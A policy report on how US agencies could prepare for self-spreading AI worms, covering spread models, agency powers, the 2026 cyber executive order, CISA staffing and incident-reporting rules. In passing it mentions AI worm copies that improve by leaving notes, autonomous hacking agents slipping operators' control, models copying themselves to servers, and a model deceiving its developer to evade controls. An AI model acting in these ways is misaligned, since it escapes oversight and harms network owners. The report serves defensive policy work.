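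Faster clean-up delays a worm only slightly if it falls well short of the threshold. Cutting the average infection from 30 days to ten lengthens the doubling time from three days to only 4.2, so a worm that started on one machine would reach a million in 12 weeks instead of about nine. Cutting it to five days still leaves R at 1.3, but the doubling time rises to almost 11 days and the same growth takes seven months.

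An attack can still do serious harm when R, the average number of new infections each infection causes, is below 1. With R at 0.925, each initial infection leads to an average of about 13 infections, counting itself, before the chain ends. An attacker who starts with one machine would therefore infect few others, but one who starts with thousands could infect tens of thousands. The NotPetya attackers, for example, started with accounting software that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used.

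### When response comes too late

In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Defenders could have stopped it by removal alone only if they had cleaned machines within about 12 seconds of infection, on average.

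| Worm | Doubling time | Removal alone works if the average infection is under | Growth in a day, if nothing slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | Runs out of targets in minutes |
| WannaCry (2017) | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours | About a million-fold |
| Toronto test worm (2026) | About 1.5 days | About 2.2 days | About 60% |
| Illustrative home-device worm | 3 days | 3.8 days | About 26% |

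The limits for the first three worms assume that nobody was removing infections while the worms spread. An incident report that reached the government a day after the first infection would be useless against Slammer and very late against WannaCry. With the home-device worm, the report would arrive while almost all vulnerable devices were still uninfected.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm spread too fast for people to respond effectively. Only defences already in place could have helped, and Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier.

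The Slammer worm spread fast partly because it was only 376 bytes. A 27-billion-parameter model is more than 30 million times larger even when compressed, and the AI worms tested so far would leave defenders days to respond. But an AI-assisted worm carries no model and could spread as fast as any earlier worm. The United States has to prepare for both kinds, and faster reporting and clean-up would help mainly against the slower kind.

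### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that a machine is either vulnerable or immune, which fits a worm with one exploit but not an adaptive worm. Suppose every machine has three weaknesses the worm could use, and owners fix each one independently. To make 87 per cent of machines immune, owners would have to fix each weakness on about 96 per cent of machines. The worm may also improve as it spreads, so b could rise during the outbreak. In Anthropic's experiments, copies improved when earlier copies left them notes.

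A machine can be reinfected if its owner removes the worm without closing the hole it came in through. An adaptive worm makes reinfection more likely, because the owner may fix the hole it used last time and leave open another that it can use.

The average length of infection also hides large differences between owners. Suppose that, in the illustrative case, defenders clean nine infections in ten in one day and the remaining tenth last 60 days. The average is then 6.9 days and R is 1.8, so the worm keeps spreading, almost entirely because of the neglected machines. Cleaning the faster nine-tenths in 12 hours would lower R only to 1.7. A rule that covers only large companies, which tend to clean up faster, would therefore do little about the worm's spread through neglected devices such as television boxes. Conficker similarly remained on millions of neglected machines.

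Real networks are also uneven, so a worm may spread quickly through one company and never reach the next. An attacker can delay the visible damage to avoid detection. The model is good for comparing policies but poor for forecasting a particular outbreak.

### Where each policy tool acts

The expected damage from an AI worm is the product of three factors, each of which policy can reduce: the chance of a release, the number of machines the worm reaches, and the damage to each machine.

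| Aim | Effect in the models | Main tools | When it has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer capable or willing attackers | Lowers the chance of a release | Rules for AI developers, prosecution | Before release |
| Fewer vulnerable machines | Lowers b | Security standards, patching orders, disclosure of flaws | Mostly before release |
| Slower spread | Lowers b | Network segmentation, blocking traffic, cutting off remote AI models | Segmentation before release; the rest during the outbreak |
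| Faster removal | Raises g | Monitoring, incident reporting, information sharing, emergency clean-up | During an outbreak that lasts days or longer |
| Less damage per infection | Leaves R alone and lowers the cost | Offline backups, limits on administrator rights, recovery plans | Before release |

Restricting attackers' access to AI works best while few people have the capability. Reducing the number of vulnerable machines helps however fast a worm spreads, but it takes time, and many home devices will never get a patch. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. In 2021, when attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners patched 80 per cent of servers within ten days and more than 92 per cent within 23. At that pace, patching would pass the 87 per cent mark in two or three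 weeks, during which the illustrative worm could double five or six times.

AI may widen this gap at first. Halstead and Righetti expect it to speed up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, but to do much less for installation, which depends on users and policy. They therefore expect risk to rise for two weeks to three months after the release of a more capable model. The longer-term effect is unclear, although developers who use AI to find flaws before selling their software should benefit within a year or so. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm into a tool that finds and patches weaknesses.

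Damage per infection deserves more attention because reducing it helps even against a worm like Slammer. Slammer carried no code to harm the machines it infected, but Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied it, told SpaceDaily in 2003 that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. NotPetya wiped its victims' machines and came close to destroying all the data of the shipping company Maersk. One server in Ghana, which held a copy of the records needed to rebuild the network, survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack. An offline backup would have given Maersk the same protection.

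## Which federal agencies are responsible, and what can they compel?

No federal agency has general authority to order American companies to keep offline backups, install a patch or disconnect an infected machine. Congress has granted cybersecurity powers by type of network or by industry, so what the government can compel depends largely on who owns the machine. For most private computers, including all home devices, officials can offer advice, sue the seller or ask a judge for a warrant.

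| Body | Main legal basis | Whom it can order | Where its orders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Civilian federal agencies | It can mostly only advise companies, states and cities |
| FBI | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other criminal laws | Nobody directly, though judges can grant it warrants | It cannot make owners or vendors fix anything |
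| National Security Agency (NSA) | Presidential directives | Operators of military and intelligence systems | It can only advise civilian agencies and companies |
| Cyber Command | Laws governing the armed forces | Military units that run defence networks | It has no authority over companies |
| National Cyber Director | Defence authorisation act for 2021 | Nobody | The director advises the president and coordinates agencies |
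| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The 2014 act and earlier technology laws | Federal agencies, through standards the commerce secretary makes compulsory | Companies and AI developers take part by choice |
| Sector regulators | A separate law for each industry | Firms they supervise | Some industries have a weak regulator or none |
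| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Communications Act of 1934 | Phone carriers, and makers and importers of radio equipment | It cannot order device owners to clean up |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, case by case | Banks, phone carriers and most non-profits are exempt |

CISA issues orders through binding operational directives, such as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, and through emergency directives when a threat is urgent. It cannot fine an agency that misses a deadline, and it depends on the White House budget office to apply pressure. A January 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA a similar power to issue directives for military and intelligence systems.

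For everyone else, CISA mostly publishes advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from four allied countries released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, a guide for organisations that use AI agents. The guide addresses attackers' ability to pass instructions from one agent to another, but companies do not have to follow it.

The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, is meant to coordinate these agencies. The director can tell the Office of Management and Budget that an agency's spending plan does not fit the national cyber strategy, but cannot make the agency patch a server.

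### Which machines the orders miss

Binding operational directives protect a small part of what a worm could infect, because most of the machines in the worm scenarios belong to businesses and households. The directives can help stop a worm from disabling a federal benefits system, and companies may choose to follow them.

CISA has one narrow power over private networks. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider for the identity of a customer with a vulnerable device, so that it can warn the customer. The device must relate to critical infrastructure, and Congress expressly excluded home computers, routers and other household devices.

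Almost no agency, therefore, has power over an infected television box like those in the Kimwolf botnet. The FCC can refuse to approve new models from manufacturers on a national security list, but that does not clean up boxes already in homes. The FTC can sue a company that sells badly secured devices. Its case against the router maker D-Link, filed in January 2017, took two and a half years to settle, whereas the illustrative home-device worm would reach a million machines in about nine weeks. The FBI could ask a judge for permission to act on infected machines. None of the three can simply order the owner to unplug the box. The government has the least power over neglected machines, the tenth that kept the worm spreading in the earlier calculation.

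Coverage is uneven even within critical infrastructure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can enforce cybersecurity standards on the high-voltage electricity grid with fines of more than $1 million a day, but they exclude most local distribution. The Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to tighten security within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried in March 2023 to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, three states sued and a court suspended the policy. The agency withdrew it that October.

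Regulators can also reverse their own rulings. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers broke into several phone companies, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. Under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling that November, calling it unlawful and ineffective.

### The March 2026 strategy

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March, sets out six broad aims, such as securing critical infrastructure and modernising federal networks. It names no agency and sets no deadlines, leaving the details to "follow-on policy vehicles". The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each aim mirrors earlier government policy and would involve several departments.

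The strategy promises to adopt and promote AI agents quickly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The term "disruption" commits the government to using agents against other people's networks as well as to defend its own. The strategy also promises AI tools that detect and deceive attackers, and efforts to secure AI data centres and models. It does not mention self-spreading software.

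The strategy is clearer about regulation. It says cyber defence should not become "a costly checklist" and promises to streamline existing rules. This departs from the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, which called for minimum security requirements in critical infrastructure. There is a good case for the change, because a company that spends its security budget on paperwork for several regulators has less left for patching. But streamlining does nothing for industries such as water, which have few federal cyber rules to remove.

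EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, found in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* that neither the strategy nor the accompanying order on cybercrime imposed new regulatory duties on its members. It also noted that the administration had not explained in detail how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its limited capacity.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed a more specific document, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives named officials tasks and, in most cases, deadlines.

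| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | The Secretary of War and the Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of military and other national security systems |
| 2 July 2026 | CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Issue binding operational directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies, expand AI defence services, and widen access to security tools |
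| 2 July 2026 | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Form a voluntary clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches |
| 2 July 2026 | White House budget office | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws |
| 1 August 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand a federal hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers |
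| None | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The compulsory parts apply to the government. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are to get easier access to security tools, in some cases including the most capable AI models, but they don't have to use them. Easier access could help a small hospital more than a mandate it can't afford to meet, if someone on its staff has time to run the tools.

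The order mentions AI agents only in its section on crime, which covers people who use them to obtain data unlawfully. Prosecution may deter a hacker who can foresee being caught, but it would do little to prevent accidents such as the Claude test incidents.

Under the order's framework, an AI developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Those partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement.

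The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though news coverage often describes it simply as a window before release. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's. That interval matters more than the 30 days for stopping a worm, because it gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have the same model. Even a long head start, though, might cover only part of the two weeks to three months of raised risk that Halstead and Righetti expect.

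A framework for frontier models would also miss the AI worms that researchers have built. Those worms ran on small open-weight models, some from China, whose developers have little reason to volunteer for NSA review. Early access could still help against an AI-assisted worm, whose author might need a frontier model to write the exploit.

By August the government had delivered at least two parts of the order. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, which it calls Gold Eagle. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Treasury's statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions. This emphasis makes sense for a project led by Treasury, but a worm would also spread to other sectors.

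The White House also says it completed the developer framework on time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would begin using it. The order requires the benchmarks to be kept secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too, but that the order does not classify the framework itself. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether the framework gives defenders any useful lead time.

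### What CISA can do with its present staff

CISA, which is responsible for much of this work, has shrunk by about a third. Greig (2026) reported in August, in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, that nearly 1,000 employees had left since President Trump returned to office. They included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations of impending ransomware attacks. House Democrats asked GAO to study the effect of the departures, saying little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge.

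The administration is now trying to rebuild CISA's workforce. In March the agency planned about 300 hires, and in June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin set a goal of about 600. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by September roughly 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for start dates. They would replace about a quarter of the staff who left, and even 600 hires would leave the agency about 400 people short of its former size. The remaining staff were dealing with an Iran-linked campaign against water utilities, preparing infrastructure operators for a possible conflict over Taiwan, and helping companies cope with the flaws that AI keeps finding.

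In May 2025 the White House also asked Congress to cut $491 million from CISA's budget of about $3 billion. Matishak (2026) reports in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* that the agency has lost millions of dollars since President Trump returned to office. He attributes the president's hostility toward the agency to its role in debunking false claims about the 2020 election.

CISA is also shifting its hiring from sector-focused advisers to general infrastructure security experts. In September its acting director, Nick Andersen, said he needed "people that can pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). The agency is replacing its industry-by-industry partnerships with a more flexible system that allows regional and cross-industry groups. Andersen argues that the old groups handled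 risks that span industries poorly, and that the one for information technology had become an "everything council".

A worm can spread across sectors, so generalists would be useful for tracking one from a supplier to a hospital to a bank. They would be less help in deciding what to disconnect, because isolating the computers that control a water plant is a different job from isolating a hospital's patient records. A mistake in either could cause harm that the worm had not caused. CISA prefers generalists partly because its resources are limited. With a full staff, it could have both generalists and sector specialists.

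CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has run it as acting director since February and has won praise from both parties. John Zangardi, a former chief information officer at Homeland Security, told Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, that morale had recovered. But the 210-day limit on Andersen's acting service was running out by early November. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that naming a nominee would pause the 210-day count and that a confirmed director helps CISA compete with other agencies for its priorities.

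That same month, the president nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data company Palantir. At the Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised to analyze its gaps. He did not commit to seeking more money, but said he would if the analysis showed a need. He also said CISA's "sole purpose" was to provide resources and information to defenders (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). This describes a service rather than a regulator, and suggests he would not seek new powers to give orders.

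It is uncertain whether LoSapio, Trump's CISA nominee, will be confirmed. At his hearing, he denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, reported that a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to place holds on the nomination, which can delay a vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

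### Who should be in charge?

Naming a lead agency for AI-enabled attacks could reduce confusion about who is responsible. A 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating major cyberattacks and Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, while intelligence officials supply information about the attacker. The June order made Treasury responsible for coordinating work on software flaws and the NSA responsible for deciding which AI models are dangerous. During the Conficker outbreak, experts had to rely on personal contacts to alert the government, and a company facing a worm today might still not know which agency to call first.

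Whether an attack is "AI-enabled" is a bad basis for dividing responsibility among agencies, because victims of an AI-assisted worm may be unable to tell that AI helped write it. If the choice of lead agency depended on AI involvement, officials could spend the first hours of an outbreak arguing over jurisdiction. A single contact point for any fast-spreading attack would solve most of the problem, since no one would first have to determine whether AI was used.

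A stronger CISA is the more natural choice because it already works across industries. Restoring its staff would require money but little new law, while giving it power to issue orders to private companies would require an act of Congress. That power could also make companies less open with CISA. They may talk to it more freely because it generally cannot punish them, and might consult lawyers first if it could. Orders would also be of little use without enough staff to explain them, check compliance and answer questions, so for now the lack of staff is a more immediate obstacle than the lack of authority.

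*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes relieving the pressure on CISA by having it design a national system for tracking breaches, then hand routine data collection to a new federally funded research centre. Such centres are independent organisations that work under government contract and can often pay technical staff more than the civil service can. The new centre could offer continuity while CISA's leadership changes, but it would take time to build and could not give orders on the government's behalf.

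Giving sector regulators more power would fit the way American law already works. These regulators know their industries, and the pipeline orders of 2021 show that a regulator with clear authority can act quickly. But pipeline companies complained that those orders were too prescriptive, and in 2022 the Transportation Security Administration rewrote them to specify results instead of methods. CSIS describes existing requirements across critical infrastructure as fragmented and slow to keep up with technology. Adding to each regulator's powers separately could make both problems worse. A worm can also enter a well-regulated bank through a supplier that no regulator supervises.

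In its failed water policy, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to find new duties in an old law. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so regulators who want lasting cyber rules need Congress to grant the authority plainly. The case for new authority is strongest for water, because utilities are often small and federal requirements are thin, but many utilities would also need money and technical help.

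The June order has already enlarged the NSA's role. The agency has technical skills and foreign intelligence that no civilian body can match, and both would help it judge how dangerous a model is. Critics of the order object to the lack of choice and to the secrecy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision about which models are covered. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as objecting that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all". He is right that developers cannot refuse the label, but the order attaches no legal duty to it. How much the label would harm a developer in practice would depend on how customers, insurers and later administrations responded to it.

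A more serious objection is that the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya came from the NSA. An agency that needs software flaws for spying has a reason to delay telling vendors about them, so it is an awkward choice to run a programme for fixing them. Having the NSA advise on how capable a model is would create less of a conflict than letting it control what happens to the flaws the model finds.

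The strategy's promise of AI-driven "disruption" raises a related problem for the NSA and Cyber Command. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, drawn from a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that operators could lose control of highly autonomous hacking agents or that an operation could spread beyond its intended scope. It recommends senior approval and a written risk assessment before high-risk offensive operations that use these agents. Approval would slow some operations, but an agent built to move through an enemy's networks would need many of the same skills as an AI worm, and the 2017 leaks show that others can obtain American cyber weapons.

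The Center for AI Standards and Innovation provides civilian expertise. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The June order does not name it, but officials designing the classified test must consult its parent agency, NIST.

Extra technical staff would significantly improve the centre's tests. The Toronto worm suggests that a tester who runs a small model without a good harness may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Just Security calls for realistic tests that follow an attack through several stages instead of isolated puzzles. The centre could also test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, including the small models that the June framework is likely to miss. CSIS wants reviews of frontier models to check whether they try to copy themselves onto other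 servers.

CSIS wants the process to be as transparent as possible, but Just Security would keep the test procedures private because developers could use them to make models better at hacking. The two aims are compatible if the centre publishes its findings and general methods but not the test tasks. Recruitment is harder to solve because, as CSIS notes, almost all of the relatively few technical experts work in the private sector. The centre also cannot stop a release or recall a model, so its warnings would help only if another agency or the companies acted on them.

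## Who should have to report incidents, and how quickly?

Federal agencies can respond to a worm on private networks only after someone tells them about it. Some industries already have to report attacks to a regulator, but no rule yet in force requires operators across critical infrastructure to report them to CISA. A 2022 law ordered CISA to write such a rule, but the White House had still not approved it in early December 2026.

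Victims and AI developers know different things about an attack. A hospital can describe what a worm did on its network but usually cannot tell whether AI helped to write it. If AI did help, the model's developer may have records of the requests. A developer may also be the first to learn that its model has broken into someone else's system. But if a worm runs on a downloaded model, the developer sees nothing, and the government has to rely on victims.

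### What victims would have to report

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The act requires an organisation to report a serious attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations and attacks to cover. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* (2024), a guide to the rule proposed in April 2024, explains the agency's choices.

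The proposal covers any organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business. It also covers smaller organisations that meet criteria for their sector, such as water systems serving at least 3,300 people, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, school districts with at least 1,000 students, and phone and internet providers of any size.

An attack has to be reported only if it is "substantial", which means it causes a serious loss of data or of control over a network, endangers the safety of operations, or disrupts the business. Unauthorised access by itself counts only if the attacker came in through a cloud provider, a similar supplier or tampered software. Victims of a worm like NotPetya, which entered through tampered accounting software, would therefore have to report it before it did any damage. A worm that got in by guessing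 a password and spread quietly might not become reportable until it caused harm, when a warning would be much less useful.

If CISA suspected that a company had failed to report an attack, it could ask the company for information. If it had no adequate answer after at least 72 hours, it could issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department could ask a court to enforce. CISA could not fine the company, but companies that ignored the rule could lose federal contracts. None of these steps applies to state or local governments. The procedure may discourage companies from hiding attacks, but it is far too slow to get a report during an outbreak.

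Companies that report get several protections. Nobody can sue them for submitting the report or use it as evidence in court, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Regulators generally cannot use information they obtained only from the report to take action against the company. These protections do not extend to answers given under subpoena, which gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed. The protections also do not cover the attack itself, so customers can still sue over lost data if they can prove their case from other evidence.

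### Where the rule stands

The act required a final rule by October 2025, but CISA missed the deadline. In February 2026 CISA reopened discussion and scheduled online meetings with industry for March and April. A lapse in the department's funding then forced it to postpone them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA held the meetings in June. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), Fein, Skeath and Leslie suggest that the meetings hinted at how the agency might settle the disputed points.

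CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office on 1 October. It was still pending in early December, according to the office's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. Reviews normally take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December, but the office can extend them. A rule this expensive generally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, to give Congress time to object, so mandatory reporting will not start before 2027.

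Nobody outside the government has seen the final text. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), noted that it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal, and advised companies to lobby the budget office quickly. Congress set the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines in the act, but CISA may have changed which organisations are covered and what counts as a substantial attack.

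In the meantime, CISA released a new form for voluntary incident reports on 9 November. It asks more detailed questions about the type of attack, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The form uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can connect reports that would otherwise look unrelated. CISA has not said whether it will use the same form for CIRCIA.

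### One attack, several reports

CIRCIA's reporting requirements would add to many existing ones. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in effect, and every state has its own data breach law. The main federal deadlines range from an hour to two months.

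| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | CISA | 1 hour | On identifying the incident |
| Operators of the high-voltage grid | CISA and the industry's warning centre | 1 hour | On deciding that the incident is reportable |
| Major pipelines | CISA | 24 hours | On identifying the incident |
| Banks | Their main federal regulator | 36 hours | On deciding that the incident is serious enough |
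| Defence contractors | Defense Department | 72 hours | On discovery |
| Public companies | Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 business days | On deciding that the incident matters to investors |
| Hospitals and health insurers | Patients and the health department | 60 days | On discovering a large breach of patient data |

Some of this variety makes sense. A grid operator's report is meant to help others defend themselves within hours, whereas patients need to know whether their records leaked, which takes time to establish. The complaint about duplication is strongest when several agencies want the same facts for the same purpose. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, points out that one attack on a utility can trigger reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable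 incident.

CIRCIA does not repeal any of these rules. It lets a company skip the report to CISA if another agency already requires much the same information in much the same time, but only once the two agencies have signed a sharing agreement. CISA cannot decide which rules qualify until it publishes its own rule, so companies may have to file twice at first. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Forthcoming rules will also give federal contractors who hold sensitive government information 72 hours to report a breach, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

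The SEC's rule is the hardest to reconcile with CIRCIA because it requires public reports. Since the end of 2023, public companies have had four business days to describe the nature, scope and timing of an attack that matters to investors (Sivesind, 2025, *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*). An announcement can alert an attacker who is still inside the network. The attorney general can delay the announcement for national security or public safety, but the company has to obtain that decision while it is dealing with the attack. Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack on it.

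Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal the requirement or narrow it sharply, the legal site freewritings.law reports. They also want a safe harbour for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), cites the White House's March cyber strategy, which promised to streamline rules. The SEC rule would add little to the defence against a worm, because CIRCIA would supply most of the same information sooner and in private. But the SEC rule is meant to protect investors, which a confidential report to CISA does not do.

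### What a 72-hour delay means

Whether CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline is fast enough depends on how quickly the worm spreads. The table applies the doubling times from the earlier spread model to that deadline and to California's 15-day deadline for AI developers.

| Worm | Growth in 72 hours | Growth in 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Out of targets | – |
| WannaCry, if nothing slowed it | Out of targets | – |
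| Toronto test worm | 4 times | About 1,000 times |
| Illustrative home-device worm | 2 times | 32 times |

For the slower worms, a three-day delay is harmful but leaves time to act. The real delay could be longer, because the clock starts when the victim realises what has happened, and agencies then have to pass the report on. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* explains that once the rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report will have 24 hours to pass it to CISA, which will have another 24 hours to share it with other agencies. If a company took the full 72 hours to report to an agency other than CISA, and that agency and CISA each took their full 24 hours, the report would reach other agencies five days after the company realised what had happened. The Toronto worm would grow about tenfold in that time.

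This problem is smaller when a worm has many victims, because CISA doesn't have to wait for all of them to report. Suppose 20 covered organisations discover the worm at about the same time and file at random times over the next 72 hours. On average, the third report would arrive after about ten hours, and three similar reports might be enough to show that something is spreading. This advantage disappears if every company's lawyers hold its report until just before the deadline.

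CISA could not shorten the deadline itself, because CIRCIA bars it from requiring reports sooner than 72 hours after the victim reasonably believes an attack has occurred. A shorter deadline would need a new act of Congress or a regulator with separate authority. The pipeline and banking rules show that large, well-staffed companies can meet shorter deadlines.

Households are a more serious gap, because they have no duty to report. An internet provider would be covered, but infected television boxes in its customers' homes don't count as an attack on the provider unless its own service suffers. The illustrative worm could therefore reach a million home devices without anyone being required to report it. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring large internet providers to report signs of self-spreading malware among their customers, without naming them. That would raise privacy questions,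 and providers would need to look only at traffic patterns they already monitor to keep their networks running.

### What a useful report would contain

The proposed CIRCIA report would include the affected systems, the flaws and methods the attacker used, technical traces others can search for, any clues to the attacker's identity, and the victim's response so far. Those details would help with almost any attack. For a worm, analysts also need to know whether it is copying itself and how fast, which they can't learn from a ticked box marked "malware".

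Two counts of infected machines, taken some hours apart, give a rough doubling time. If there were N₁ infections at first and N₂ after a time t, then:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

A company that finds 40 infected machines at 9 a.m. and 160 at 9 p.m. can estimate that the worm is doubling every six hours. This estimate covers only one network, and it will overstate the worm's speed if staff are merely finding old infections. CISA could still use a handful of such estimates to tell whether it has days or only minutes to respond.

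Reports on an adaptive worm should also state whether it entered different machines in different ways, because a single patch will not stop a worm that does. Responders should note any AI model files they find and any outside model service the worm contacts. The service's operator may be able to cut the worm off, so sending the service's address within an hour could be more useful than sending a complete report on the third day. It would also help to know what removed the worm and whether it came back.

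Collecting evidence takes longer than counting infected machines. CIRCIA would require victims to keep logs, copies of affected disks and memory, and messages from the attacker for two years after their last report. Copies of memory could be especially valuable in an AI-driven attack because they may show the instructions and notes that the AI model was using. But a hospital that wants its computers back will be tempted to wipe them immediately, and wiping them quickly also slows the worm. The best compromise is to preserve evidence from a few representative machines and clean the rest immediately, but CISA would have to accept that sample as sufficient.

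### What AI developers have to report

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents, though Congress could still override both. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

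| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

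If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's deadline falls to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police. The state exempts the reports from its public-records law. The penalties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, and loss of control over a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially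 greater risk of catastrophe.

These definitions leave out most misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It had discovered the campaign in September and said it had alerted victims and the authorities. SB 53 probably would not have required a report if it had been in force, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer that caught a customer building a worm would have no clear duty to report it until the worm caused a catastrophe.

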